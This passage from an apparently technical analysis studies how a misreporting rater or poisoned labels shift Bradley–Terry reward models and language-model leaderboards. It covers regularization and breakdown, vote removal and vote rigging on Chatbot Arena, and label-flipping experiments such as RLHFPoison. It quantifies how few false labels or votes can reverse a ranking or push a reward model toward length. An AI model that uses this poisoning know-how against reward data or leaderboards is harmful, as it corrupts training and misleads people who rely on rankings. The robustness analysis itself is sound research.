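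The assumption that the features stay fixed is exactly true if the developer freezes a network and trains only a final linear layer on top of it. Most reward models instead learn their features from the same comparisons, so a false answer can change what the features measure as well as how much weight each one gets. H takes every x as given, so it describes only the change in weights, and the full effect has to be measured by experiment. Kleine Buening and colleagues also assume a known feature map and leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

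## Near-unanimous raters, upper bounds and regularization

The slope for a rater who always picks A is 1/p, which grows without limit as the honest raters approach unanimity against A. If they never pick A, so that p = 0, there is no slope at all. The fitted gap is minus infinity without the rater, and with a rater who always picks A it is

gap = log(ε/(1 − ε)).

The gap is −6.9 at a share of 0.1 per cent, −4.6 at 1 per cent and −2.2 at 10 per cent. It follows the logarithm of the share even at the smallest shares, whereas for small positive p it is first linear over a short range. The shift from the absence baseline is infinite even if the rater supplies only one comparison.

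Measured against the truthful baseline, the shift is finite and barely depends on the rater's share ε when ε is small. If the rater's true rate for A is t, lying adds about log(1/t) to the gap. For t = 0.1 this is 2.3, whether the rater supplies 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent of a very large pool. A's reward is much lower with the smaller share, but the lie still multiplies A's odds by about ten.

No solver returns minus infinity, so the absence baseline also depends on when the solver stops. With gradient steps of size 1 from a gap of 0, the fit without the rater reaches about −6.9 after 1,000 steps and −9.2 after 10,000. The fit with a 1 per cent rater has settled at −4.6 by the 1,000th step, so an operator would measure a shift of 2.3 at 1,000 steps and 4.6 at 10,000 from the same answers. Butler and Whelan warn that when a Bradley–Terry solver reaches its iteration limit, the usual reason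 is an infinite estimate.

### When the estimate is finite

With more than two responses, an infinite estimate can be harder to spot. Lester Ford showed in 1957 that the estimate is infinite exactly when the responses can be split into two groups, one of which won every comparison with the other. A single undefeated response is enough, and so is a group of responses that lose to each other but never to a response outside the group.

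Butler and Whelan turn this condition into a test on a graph with an arrow from each winner to the loser. If paths along the arrows run both ways between two responses, the fitted win rate between them is strictly between 0 and 1. If a path runs only one way, the response at its start has a fitted win rate of 1 against the response at its end. If no path runs either way, every win rate from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

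One false answer can change the estimated reward gap for a pair it didn't involve. Suppose honest raters compare each pair of A, B and C 100 times. They pick B and C equally often when comparing those two, and never pick A. A's estimated reward is then minus infinity relative to the other two. If another rater picks A over B once, a path of wins runs from A through B to C, and all the estimated gaps become finite. A's estimated reward is now about 5.3 below both B's and C's, although nobody has ever picked A over C.

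More answers can only add arrows, so a rater who labels the same pairs as everyone else can make an infinite estimate finite by joining the pool, but can't make a finite estimate infinite. But relative to the truthful baseline, a rater who lies can make a finite estimate infinite by withholding the only win that kept some response's reward finite.

Sparse data often fail Ford's condition. If a developer samples two new responses for every prompt and has each pair compared once, every response is either undefeated or winless, and no comparison links one prompt to another. Ranking more responses per prompt doesn't help if only one rater ranks them. The fifteen pairs from a ranking of six responses all agree with that ranking, so widening the gaps between the rewards always improves the fit.

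Even in a well-connected set of comparisons, a response can win or lose every time by chance, which leaves it without a finite maximum-likelihood estimate. Among 100 equally good responses with five comparisons each, this will happen to about six. A response with a 99 per cent chance of winning each comparison has a 61 per cent chance of being undefeated after 50.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) gives a condition that a developer can check before collecting answers, given a guess at the rewards. It uses the information matrix H for the case where each response has its own reward. The smallest eigenvalue of H is always zero, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the comparison probabilities. If the second-smallest eigenvalue is at least 2 log(d)/n, for d responses and n comparisons, Ford's condition fails with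 probability at most 2/√d.

For 100 equally good responses and a balanced schedule, this requires about 1,800 comparisons. If the best and worst rewards can differ by 4, the lower bound Bong and Rinaldo use for the eigenvalue raises the figure to about 26,000, or five per pair. In both cases the guarantee allows a 20 per cent chance of failure. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller pools may well succeed. Still, it shows how quickly lopsided contests increase the data needed.

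A finite estimate is easier to obtain when responses share features, because there are fewer weights than responses. For a reward that is linear in features, the estimate is finite and unique unless some non-zero weight vector θ gives every winner at least as high a reward as the response it beat. Such a θ always exists if there are as many features as comparisons and the feature differences are linearly independent.

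### A ceiling from the honest raters' loss

When the honest raters' answers alone give a finite fit, a short argument limits how far one rater can move it, for any number of responses or features. Let L_h(θ) be the average loss on the honest comparisons, meaning the negative of their average log-likelihood, and let L_r(θ) be the same for the misreporting rater. The honest fit θ₀ minimizes L_h, and the pooled fit θ̂ minimizes (1 − ε)L_h + εL_r. The pooled fit therefore does at least as well as θ₀ on the pool:

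(1 − ε)L_h(θ̂) + εL_r(θ̂) ≤ (1 − ε)L_h(θ₀) + εL_r(θ₀).

Rearranging gives

L_h(θ̂) − L_h(θ₀) ≤ (ε/(1 − ε)) × (L_r(θ₀) − L_r(θ̂)).

Since L_r(θ̂) can't be negative, the honest raters' excess loss at θ̂ is at most ε/(1 − ε) times the misreporting rater's loss at the honest fit. If the honest data satisfy the condition for a finite estimate, their loss grows without limit as θ moves away in any direction, so this bound on the loss also bounds θ̂.

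This cap is loose at small shares. The next table compares it with the exact shift for two responses when p = 0.5 and the rater always picks A. That rater's loss at the honest fit is log 2, or 0.693.

| Share (ε) | Exact shift | Ceiling from the excess loss | Ceiling using the rater's actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.075 | 0.004 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.237 | 0.040 |
| 0.10 | 0.201 | 0.795 | 0.448 |
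| 0.50 | 1.10 | 2.63 | None |

When the misreporting rater's share ε is 0.1 per cent, the upper bound derived from excess loss is 37 times the true shift. Near its minimum, the honest loss grows with the square of the shift, so a bound on excess loss proportional to ε gives a bound on the shift proportional to √ε. The true shift is proportional to ε.

The bound is loose because dropping L_r(θ̂) treats the rater's loss as if it fell to zero, when it actually falls very little if the fit barely moves. At p = 0.5 the rater's loss falls by at most half the shift, and using this in the inequality gives the bound in the last column. This bound is about twice the exact value at small shares, but at a share of one half it is no longer finite.

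The excess-loss ceiling is more useful when the honest raters are nearly unanimous. At p = 0.01 and a 10 per cent share, it limits the shift to 4.3, which is enough to rule out the linear prediction of 10 (slope times share). The exact shift is 2.49.

At p = 0 the rater's loss at the honest fit is infinite and the ceiling is useless, but comparing the pooled fit with θ = 0 still gives a limit. With all weights at zero, every comparison costs log 2 whatever its features or answer. The pooled fit must do at least as well, so

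L_h(θ̂) ≤ log 2/(1 − ε).

For p = 0 and a 10 per cent share, this keeps the fitted gap below 0.15. The actual gap is −2.2, so the limit is again loose, but we can calculate it without knowing how the rater answered.

### Breakdown towards zero

Comparing the loss with log 2 also helps explain the collapse towards zero described in the previous section. *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* (Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck, 2002) proves this collapse for severe outliers. The estimate can't go to infinity instead, because setting all weights to zero always gives a loss of log 2 per comparison, however extreme the added points are.

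The collapse requires extreme features. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons the two responses differ by one unit of one feature, and the response with more of it wins 75 times. The table shows how the feature's weight changes when someone adds a single comparison in which the response with more of the feature loses.

| Feature difference in the added comparison | Fitted weight |
|---|---|
| No comparison added | 1.10 |
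| 1 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 100 | −0.011 |
| 1,000 | −0.004 |

At a difference of 1,000, even a weight of 0.1 would predict a win with near certainty and incur a loss of 100 on that one comparison, more than the fit could reduce the loss on all the others combined. Beyond a difference of 50, the weight turns slightly negative and then approaches zero from below as the difference grows. An attacker who wants to push p weights toward zero can add two such comparisons per feature, one won and one lost, so that a weight of either sign incurs a large loss.

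The second row of the table applies to a rater with assigned pairs. This rater needs 50 false answers, one third of the enlarged pool, to bring the weight to zero, while an attacker who chooses the features needs about 1 per cent.

Not every extreme comparison does harm. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) shows that the influence function approaches zero for some extreme points, called good leverage points, whose answers agree with the fit. In the example above, if the expected response won a comparison with a difference of 1,000, the weight would barely change.

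False answers on ordinary pairs can also distort the estimate. *Robust Inference with Binary Data* (Victoria-Feser, 2002) finds that both misclassified responses and extreme features can make the maximum-likelihood estimate misleading. For example, the rater in the previous section who clicked at random shrank the honest weight without controlling the features.

The classical breakdown point also misses this kind of harm, because it counts only infinite shifts and a shrink from 3 to 0 is finite. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, note that in logistic regression, a procedure that ignores the data and always returns zero has a breakdown point of 1, the highest possible. A high breakdown point therefore doesn't show that a reward estimate still reflects what the honest raters want.

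### A squared penalty

Developers can keep rewards finite by adding a penalty to the loss. For two responses, add (λ/2)r² to the average loss, where r is the reward gap. The condition for the fit becomes

m − σ(r) = λr,

where m is the pooled win rate as before. The fit no longer reproduces the pooled win rate, and the mismatch is proportional to the gap. Differentiating with respect to the share gives

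dr/dε = (q − p)/(σ(1 − σ) + λ).

The penalty keeps the slope at or below 1/λ even as the prediction approaches certainty, when the denominator would otherwise fall to zero. The table shows the fitted gap when the honest raters never pick A and the misreporting rater always does.

| Share (ε) | No penalty | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −∞ | −5.25 | −3.36 | −1.63 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −4.24 | −3.14 | −1.59 |
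| 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.89 | −2.51 | −1.43 |
| 0.10 | −2.20 | −2.17 | −1.99 | −1.24 |

With the penalty, the shift is again roughly proportional to the misreporting rater's share when that share is small. At λ = 0.01 the slope is 23.5, so a 1 per cent share should move the gap by 0.235, and the exact shift is 0.218. The linear range ends at a share of roughly 1.5λ, which is about 0.17 per cent for λ = 0.001, 1.3 per cent for λ = 0.01 and 15 per cent for λ = 0.1. For larger shares the shift approaches its value without a penalty, and at a 10 per cent share a penalty with λ = 0.001 or 0.01 makes little difference.

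The penalty also reduces the effect of lying. For a rater with a 1 per cent share and a true rate of 0.1, the lie raises the gap by 2.3 without a penalty and by 0.19 at λ = 0.01.

Regularization protects the estimate most when the honest raters nearly agree. A penalty of λ = 0.01 cuts the slope from 100 to 20 at p = 0.01, but only from 2 to 1.92 at p = 0.5.

In exchange, the penalty reduces accuracy even when no rater misreports. At λ = 0.01 and p = 0, the fit predicts that A will win 3.4 per cent of the time. Without a penalty, a rater with a 3.4 per cent share who always picked A would produce the same gap. At λ = 0.1, an honest win rate of 90 per cent gives a gap of 1.24 instead of 2.20.

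If the developer adds a fixed penalty to the total loss rather than to the average, λ shrinks as the pool grows. Adding r²/2 to the total gives λ = 0.01 over 100 comparisons but 0.00001 over 100,000, which is too small to matter for most values of the misreporting rater's share. A penalty that steadies the estimate in a small pilot can lose nearly all its effect in a full dataset, even if that share stays the same. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the same penalty setting to fit each person's answers in two studies, one on food donations with 45 questions per person and one on kidney allocation with about 480. Relative to the average loss, the penalty was therefore about ten times as strong in the food study.

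### Many weights

With many features, the usual penalty is (ρ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The matching condition becomes

average of σ(θ·x)x = average of m(x)x − ρθ.

Wojtowicz and colleagues derive this in terms of impact, the average effect of the deployed system on its users. The penalty shifts the impact by exactly −ρθ, so a pooled fit is no longer exactly equivalent to a randomly chosen rater. The error is small when ρ or the fitted weights are small.

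The slope is now

dθ/dε = (H + ρI)⁻¹E[(q(x) − p(x))x],

where I is the identity matrix and H uses the predictions of the penalized fit. The average on the right doesn't change with the share, and multiplying by (H + ρI)⁻¹ can lengthen a vector by a factor of at most 1/ρ. The length of the total shift is therefore at most (ε/ρ) times the length of that average, for every share and not only for small ones. This bound is proportional to ε, unlike the excess-loss ceiling, and it holds even if the honest data are separable.

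The penalty has the greatest effect in directions that the data barely cover. In the earlier example of length and citations, the two features went together in 98 per cent of pairs. A rater who favoured length only when it was the sole difference produced slopes of 1.01 for length and −0.99 for citations. With ρ = 0.01, these slopes shrink to 0.21 and −0.20.

However, the same penalty makes false answers about length raise the reward for citing a source. For a rater who picks the longer response whenever the lengths differ, the slopes without the penalty were 2.00 for length and 0 for citations. With ρ = 0.01 they are 1.18 and 0.78, even though the rater is indifferent to citations. Two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight and give the same prediction in most pairs, so the penalty spreads the effect of these answers across both features.

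The penalty above depends on the units of the features. Davies and Gather instead propose penalizing the squared linear predictor, which in a reward model is the reward gap on each pair, and they replace the log-likelihood with squared error. Their penalty prevents infinite weights on separable data however the developer scales the features. In the example of length and citations, it would restrain the sum of the two weights much more than their difference, so it would protect less against selective lies.

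The lasso, a penalty on the absolute size of each weight, sets small weights to exactly zero. Chi and Scott tested it with one relevant feature and 999 irrelevant ones, and found that adding outliers quickly made the relevant feature's weight hard to tell from the noise. Their outliers had unusual features, but false labels can have a similar effect. Suppose honest raters pick the response with more of some feature 60 per cent of the time, in pairs that differ by one unit of that feature alone. With a penalty of 0.08 times the absolute weight, the fit keeps the feature only if its pooled win rate is more than 0.08 away from one half. A rater who always picks the response with less of the feature can remove it from the model by supplying 3.3 per cent of the comparisons.

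### Limits on size, and the fitted order

A developer can also set a hard limit B on the size of the gap. Bong and Rinaldo note that an estimate with bounded rewards exists even when the unrestricted one does not, but that choosing the bound requires prior knowledge that developers often lack.

A hard limit changes the share curve differently from a penalty. With B = 4 and p = 0, the gap stays at −4 until the misreporting rater's share reaches 1.8 per cent. Above that, it follows the unrestricted curve, starting with a slope of about 57. A rater just below 1.8 per cent therefore has no effect, but would have a strong one with a slightly larger share.

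Limiting the length of θ also makes a system's choices more random. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that, for a system that follows the average of people's weights, the resulting loss is at most 2e^(−g) times the greatest achievable total welfare, where g is the smallest non-zero reward gap on any deployment query after scaling θ to the limit. The bound is 3.7 per cent for g = 4, but it is not useful when some gap is close to zero.

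With two responses, neither the squared penalty nor the hard limit changes the reversal threshold. For every λ and every B, the fitted gap is zero at m = 1/2 and otherwise has the same sign as m − 1/2. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with many responses and a balanced schedule, rewards fitted with a squared penalty still rank the responses by average win rate.

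## How small a share matters: sampling noise and public leaderboards

Even if every rater is honest, a fresh sample of the same raters' answers would give a slightly different fitted reward. The standard error is the typical size of that difference. Chance often shifts the fitted reward by less than one standard error but almost never by several.

### When the shift exceeds the noise

For two responses and a pool of n comparisons, the standard error of the win rate is about √(p(1 − p)/n). The rater moves the win rate by ε(q − p). The shift is therefore larger than one standard error when

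ε > √(p(1 − p)/n) / |q − p|.

Converting to the reward gap divides both the shift and the standard error by roughly p(1 − p), so the same condition applies to the gap if the shift is small. If honest raters split evenly, the misreporting rater always picks A, and there are 10,000 comparisons, the standard error is half a percentage point and the threshold is a share of 1 per cent. The table gives this threshold for other pools, with the number of answers in brackets.

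| Comparisons (n) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% (32) | 9.5% (95) | 0.32% (3) |
| 10,000 | 1.0% (100) | 3.0% (300) | 0.10% (10) |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10% (1,000) | 0.30% (3,000) | 0.010% (100) |

If a rater's share of the pool stays fixed, more data reduce the sampling noise but not the shift that rater causes. In a pool of a million comparisons, a rater with a 1 per cent share who always picks A shifts the estimated reward gap in an even contest by 0.020, or ten standard errors. The 95 per cent confidence interval then runs from about 0.016 to 0.024 and excludes the honest raters' gap of zero. If the rater instead supplies a fixed number of answers, the shift shrinks as the pool grows. A hundred picks of A shift the estimate by one standard error in a pool of 10,000, but by a tenth of a standard error in a pool of a million.

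The interval is too narrow because the usual calculation treats every comparison as an independent draw. Huang and colleagues point out that this is often untrue of real preference data, for instance when the same person answers several prompts. An operator who keeps rater identities could resample whole raters instead of single answers. A given rater would then appear zero, one or more times in each resample, which adds a standard error of about ε|q − p| to the win rate. This is the size of the shift that the rater causes, so the interval would at least be wide enough to show that such a shift is possible.

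### Leaderboards as a test

Language model leaderboards are a good place to test this. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes by maximum likelihood. Each model has its own score, just as each response had its own reward in the earlier examples.

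A leaderboard has a hundred or so scores, so anyone who has the votes can change a few votes and recompute the scores exactly. Huang and colleagues needed less than three minutes on a personal computer to test the first and fifth places in a set of about 50,000 votes. Retraining a neural reward model for every change would take far longer. The code behind LMArena's leaderboard is also public, as *Arena-Rank*, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) commits the site to releasing part of its data so that outsiders can audit the ranking.

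The site doesn't match the theory exactly. It counts a tie as half a win for each model, and its current code also reweights votes to correct for unequal sampling, so a rater's share of the total weight can differ from their share of the votes. The experiments below change individual votes without tracking who cast them, so estimating a single rater's effect takes some arithmetic.

The displayed scores use a scale from chess. A model that leads by d points should win with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Setting this equal to σ(g) gives

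d = 400g/log(10) ≈ 174g,

where log is the natural logarithm. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, give the same formula, and bryanyzhu (2024), in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system*, reproduces code from the site with the same two constants, 10 and 400. The conversion is easy to get wrong. Huang and colleagues define scores in natural log-odds and then describe the displayed score as 400 times the fitted score plus a constant. Taken literally, this would make one unit worth 400 points. Multiplying by 400 is right only if the score is a base-10 logarithm of the odds.

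At 174 points per unit, a rater with a 10 per cent share who always picks A moves the score gap in an even contest by 35 points, and one with a 1 per cent share moves it by 3.5. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on a model before listing it. If those contests are roughly even and the opponents' scores are already well known, the new score has a standard error of about 11 points. A voter who supplied 32 of the 1,000 votes could shift the score by the same amount.

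### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to delete to change the order at the top. For two models on either side of a rank boundary, they used influence functions to estimate which votes most supported the current order, deleted those votes, and refitted the scores. They started with the most closely matched models, and the deleted votes could involve any pair of models.

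In a public set of 57,477 human votes from Chatbot Arena, deleting two votes (the 0.003 per cent mentioned earlier) changed which model ranked first. The top two models were preview versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, though the paper is inconsistent about which one led. Both deleted votes were losses by the runner-up to much weaker models, Vicuna-13B and StripedHyena-Nous-7B. In one, the user had asked how to package Python classes, and in the other, the user had asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV. When Huang and colleagues showed the answers to GPT-5.1, it judged the GPT-4 answer clearly better both times.

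Any search for votes with large effects will turn up upsets, so finding them doesn't show that the two users lied, or even that they were careless.

In the same data, changing the membership of the top three took 29 deletions, changing the top five took three, and changing the top ten or the top twenty took only one.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues extended the analysis to reversed and added votes. They stopped searching at 5 per cent of the data. The next table shows how many changes each study needed to replace the leader. Its figures for added votes assume that the attacker chooses both the pair and the winner.

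| Dataset | Comparisons | Removed, Huang and colleagues | Removed, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversed | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Chatbot Arena, language-model judge | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
| Vision Arena | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 | None found |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 | None found |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 | None found |
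| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 | 55 |

Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it. Adding nine votes to the human votes from Chatbot Arena was enough even when the attacker could choose only which two models to compare and the currently higher-ranked model had to win. Choosing the pairs alone therefore gives an attacker considerable influence.

Either search can miss a smaller set of changes. Huang and colleagues warn of masking, in which several votes matter a great deal together but none looks important alone. The two removal columns suggest that searches do miss smaller sets in practice. For WebDev Arena, which compares models at web development, one search found a set of 18 votes and the other a set of 179. If the two studies fitted the same model to the same data, someone using the second search and checking only removals of up to 1 per cent would have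 wrongly judged this leaderboard stable.

### Why MT-Bench is sturdier

MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions written to separate strong models from weak ones. Its 58 expert-level human labelers, mostly graduate students, compared six models. Changing the top-ranked model required either removing 92 votes (2.7 per cent of the data) or reversing 46 (1.4 per cent). Huang and colleagues think the expert labelers and careful questions are the likely reason it took that many.

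The margin between the models probably matters more directly. Basketball results contain no careless votes, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. When a language model replaced the experts as judge of the MT-Bench answers, changing the leader still required removing 1.7 per cent of the votes. Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the margin by taking every contest involving the second-placed model out of the Chatbot Arena data. Changing the leader then required removing 38 votes instead of two. With the second- to fifth-placed models all excluded, it required removing 63. Good questions and careful labelers may help by widening the margins, but 63 votes is still only about 0.1 per cent of the original data, so margins at the top may not explain the whole difference.

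### Random changes and confidence intervals

Random deletions have much less effect. Huang and colleagues removed a random 1 per cent of each dataset 100 times. The leader kept first place in every trial on every dataset except the human votes from Chatbot Arena. There, it kept first place in 77 trials, and in 97 when they removed only 0.1 per cent.

Those two figures are enough to estimate how close the contest was. Deleting a random 1 per cent of the votes moves a score gap by about a tenth of its standard error. Since 23 per cent of such deletions changed the order, the original gap must have been about 0.07 standard errors. The trials that deleted 0.1 per cent of the votes imply a gap of about 0.06 standard errors. A fresh sample of 57,477 votes would have been almost as likely to put the other model first as to produce the same order.

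The rest of the ranking is also insensitive to a few random changes. Oyarhoseini and colleagues measured changes in the ranking with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair and −1 when they disagree on every pair. Thirty well-chosen reversals in the Chatbot Arena data lowered τ to about 0.985, so roughly 15 of the 2,016 pairs of models swapped places. Thirty random changes left τ close to 1. Deleting all the votes on one influential model, as a site might when it retires the model, moved 28 others, at least one by ten places.

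A misreporting rater falls between the random and the targeted changes, because the rater can't choose the pairs but gives false answers that all push in a consistent direction. Even random answers can matter if there are enough of them. Huang and colleagues cite work by Zhao, Rush and Goyal in which random labels on 10 per cent of votes moved two models by up to five places. In a large pool with a balanced schedule, a rater who flips coins pulls every average win rate towards one half by the same proportion, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The shifts in that work must therefore have come from chance, an uneven schedule or random labels that fell mostly on particular models.

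Rankings that account for uncertainty are harder to overturn, though how much harder depends on the rule. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a strict rule that requires the lower-ranked model to overtake the other by enough that their 95 per cent confidence intervals no longer overlap. Meeting this rule took about 13 times as many changes on average as swapping the two models' order. In the Chatbot Arena data, at the boundary between ranks 22 and 23, the number of removals needed rose from 2 to 19 and the number of reversals from 1 to 12. The researchers chose the boundary in each dataset where the strict rule was closest to being met, so these figures don't apply to first place.

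Huang and colleagues tested a looser rule, under which models share a rank when their intervals overlap. Removing 29 votes changed the set of models in first place on Chatbot Arena. On Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, it took 25 removals to change the result under the looser rule and 61 under the plain order. A model can join or leave a tied group when the ends of two intervals barely cross, so a few votes can change these ranks too. Intervals still help readers see which differences to ignore. LMArena now reports a raw rank and a rank spread next to each score.

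### Adding votes to a larger pool

Min and colleagues come closest to studying a rater who is assigned pairs. In their simulations, the site picks the two models, and the manipulator can only choose how to vote or abstain. They used a copy of about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models to avoid contaminating the live leaderboard. Adding hundreds of votes, well under a tenth of a per cent of the pool, could improve a model's rank. In one simulation of about 27,000 new votes, between 1 and 2 per cent of the pool, the favoured model climbed 15 places, compared with one place after the same number of ordinary votes.

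These results require false votes on contests that don't include the favoured model. If the manipulator votes falsely only when that model appears, moving it up one place can take more than 10,000 contests. The model appears in roughly 1 per cent of contests, so only about 100 of every 10,000 votes would be false.

In Huang and colleagues' removal experiments, by contrast, every deleted vote involved at least one of the two models that swapped places. The findings are compatible because a search through existing votes can select only the most effective ones, while a manipulator who has to vote on whatever pair comes up gains by casting less effective votes too.

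### What an ordinary rater would need

The reversal threshold gives an estimate for one rater whose pairs come from the same draw as everyone else's. The 57,477 human votes cover 64 models, so an average model takes part in about 1,800 contests. Removing two of the runner-up's losses put it ahead of the leader. If the schedule is balanced and ties are ignored, the leader's advantage was therefore worth at most about two wins, which is a difference in average win rates of G = 2/1,800, or 0.0011.

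A rater who always votes for the runner-up and against the leader has G′ = 1, so the threshold G/(G + G′) is about 0.11 per cent. Such a rater would need about 60 votes to reverse the top two, while removing two well-chosen votes is enough. Most of the 60 votes don't affect the order of the top two, because only about four include either model. The required share is somewhat larger than an average PRISM participant's 0.07 per cent.

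The estimate depends heavily on how the rater misreports. If the rater votes as the others do except when the two leaders are paired, the threshold rises to about 7 per cent, because there are 2,016 possible pairs and the rater would have to wait thousands of votes to see that pair twice.

For MT-Bench, a similar calculation gives a much higher threshold. Each of its six models takes part in a third of the comparisons, or about 1,120. Reversing one vote closes the gap between the top two by two wins if the vote was between them, and by one win if it involved only one of them. The 46 reversals therefore correspond to a gap of 46 to 92 wins, and a threshold of 4 to 8 per cent. An average labeler supplied 1.7 per cent of the votes, and so probably could not have changed the leader even by always voting for the runner-up and against the leader.

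### A changed order and a large shift

These experiments are consistent with the smooth curves derived earlier. Suppose the runner-up on Chatbot Arena won about three quarters of its 1,800 contests. Removing one loss to a weak model then raises its fitted score by about 0.0026, and removing two raises it by 0.005, or one displayed point. Random deletions give a similar estimate. The standard error of the gap is about 13 points under the same assumptions, and 0.07 of that is also about one point. Such a small shift changed the order because the two models were almost tied, with the leader predicted to beat the runner-up 50.1 per cent of the time.

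Under the same assumptions, a rater with a 1 per cent share who always favours the runner-up over the leader would shift the gap between them by about nine points. This is less than one standard error but far more than is needed to reverse their order. The shift of 2.49 in the earlier example with p = 0.01 would be more than 430 points on this scale, but it left the order unchanged.

A company that advertises first place cares about a one-point reversal, but in policy training with β = 1, a one-point shift changes the odds of one response against another by only about half a per cent.

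## Experiments on reward models built from neural networks

The fixed-feature formulas fail when a neural network learns its own features, so measuring the effect of false answers requires training the network again. The information matrix H changes whenever the features do, even if the predictions stay the same. The matching condition holds only where the log-likelihood has zero slope, and developers stop training before that point, after one to five passes through the data in most of the experiments below. Most pairs also appear only once, with a single label, so they have no recorded win rate to match, and the network has to pool answers across similar pairs or memorize individual labels. A rare feature may also appear almost entirely in one rater's comparisons, in which case that rater's share of the comparisons involving the feature is far above ε.

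### Random errors

Most experiments reverse labels at random. This most closely resembles a rater who clicks without reading. Half of that rater's answers are wrong by chance, so a rater who supplies a fraction ε of the labels reverses about ε/2 of all labels.

Reversing a fraction s of all labels multiplies every win rate's distance from one half by 1 − 2s. The responses stay in the same order until s reaches 50 per cent, but the reward gaps shrink. In theory, a reward model's accuracy, the percentage of test pairs on which it scores the preferred response higher, should therefore stay fairly flat as s rises and then collapse.

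In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma with 2 billion, on 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences between chatbot replies. Wu reversed 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the labels. DeBERTa lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy with 10 per cent of labels reversed and stayed above 61 per cent accuracy with 30 per cent reversed, then fell to chance at 50 per cent. The average reward gap declined steadily as more labels were reversed. By Wu's estimate, it halved at 16.3 per cent reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6 per cent for Gemma.

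The two-response formula fits neither figure well. It predicts that the gap will halve at 25 per cent false labels if honest raters are almost evenly split, 19 per cent if they agree 90 per cent of the time, and 11 per cent if they agree 98 per cent of the time. The formula's maximum is 25 per cent, so Gemma was more robust than it allows. DeBERTa's figure would require honest raters to agree about 94 per cent of the time, but Wu's participants agreed with the HH-RLHF labels only 56 per cent of the time. Both figures are estimates from a smooth curve through five measured fractions, so they depend partly on the curve's shape.

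Random reversals did more than shrink the reward. The correlation between a response's length and its reward rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent of labels reversed. With fixed, normally distributed features, random reversals would shrink every weight in the same proportion and leave this correlation unchanged. Wu then generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the best one. As judged by the clean reward model, the benefit over picking at random shrank as the fraction of false labels rose, and it vanished at 50 per cent. The order of the responses must therefore have changed, because shrinking all rewards equally would leave the same response first.

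Other experiments also show accuracy falling slowly at first. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced 25, 50 or 100 per cent of labels with random ones. Accuracy on RewardBench, a public test for reward models, fell from 84.3 per cent with clean labels to 80.4, 75.7 and 53.2 per cent respectively. The first half of the replacements lowered accuracy by 8.6 points and the second half by 22.5. Systematic errors in calibration had much less effect, leaving accuracy between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent. In *PaTaRM* (2025), the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model fell to chance when half the labels were false.

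Raters can disagree with the true ranking through random error, without misreporting. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6 per cent differed from the labels that a rater without random error would have given. The relationship between model size and performance kept the same form, though the fit was slightly looser. The likelihood already allows for this kind of error, and more comparisons average it out.

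### Errors in a consistent direction

Real raters often err in a consistent direction. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic bias among inconsistent annotators in two datasets. Removing those annotators changed the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. This figure measures the change in labels relative to leaving those annotators out, and the effect on a trained reward model could be larger or smaller.

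*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the misreporting rater considered here. The researchers trained a reward model based on the language model LLaMA-7B on safety comparisons from a dataset of about 330,000, then used it to train a language model. They made two versions of the data, each with 5 per cent of the labels reversed to favour the longer response. In one, they chose these labels at random from those that favoured the shorter response, which resembles adding a rater who always picks the longer one. If honest raters prefer the shorter response half the time, that rater would have to label about 10 per cent of the comparisons to reverse 5 per cent. In the other version, they selected labels for their effect.

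| Labels reversed | Test pairs where the longer response scores higher | Safety accuracy | Average answer length (tokens) | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 69.9% | 63.1 | 7.4% |
| 5%, random | 46.1% | 69.9% | 73.5 | 13.7% |
| 5%, selected | 50.2% | 69.0% | 85.6 | 9.9% |

The random version increased the reward model's preference for length by 4.5 points, about as much as the labels had shifted. The match may be partly luck, because the measure counts only which response scores higher, not by how much. The reward model's safety accuracy hardly changed, but the language model trained on this reward gave harmful answers almost twice as often, which an operator who checked only the reward model's accuracy would have missed.

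Wang and colleagues also tried fractions of 1, 3, 10 and 20 per cent. They concluded that the selected version needed at least 3 per cent, because at 1 per cent neither version produced longer answers than the clean model on more than half the prompts. Counting the prompts with longer answers may hide small effects, so the curve may not start as flat as it looks. In another of their experiments, the average answer grew from 65.3 to 67.1 tokens although only 46 per cent of answers were longer.

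### Finding biased labels with influence functions

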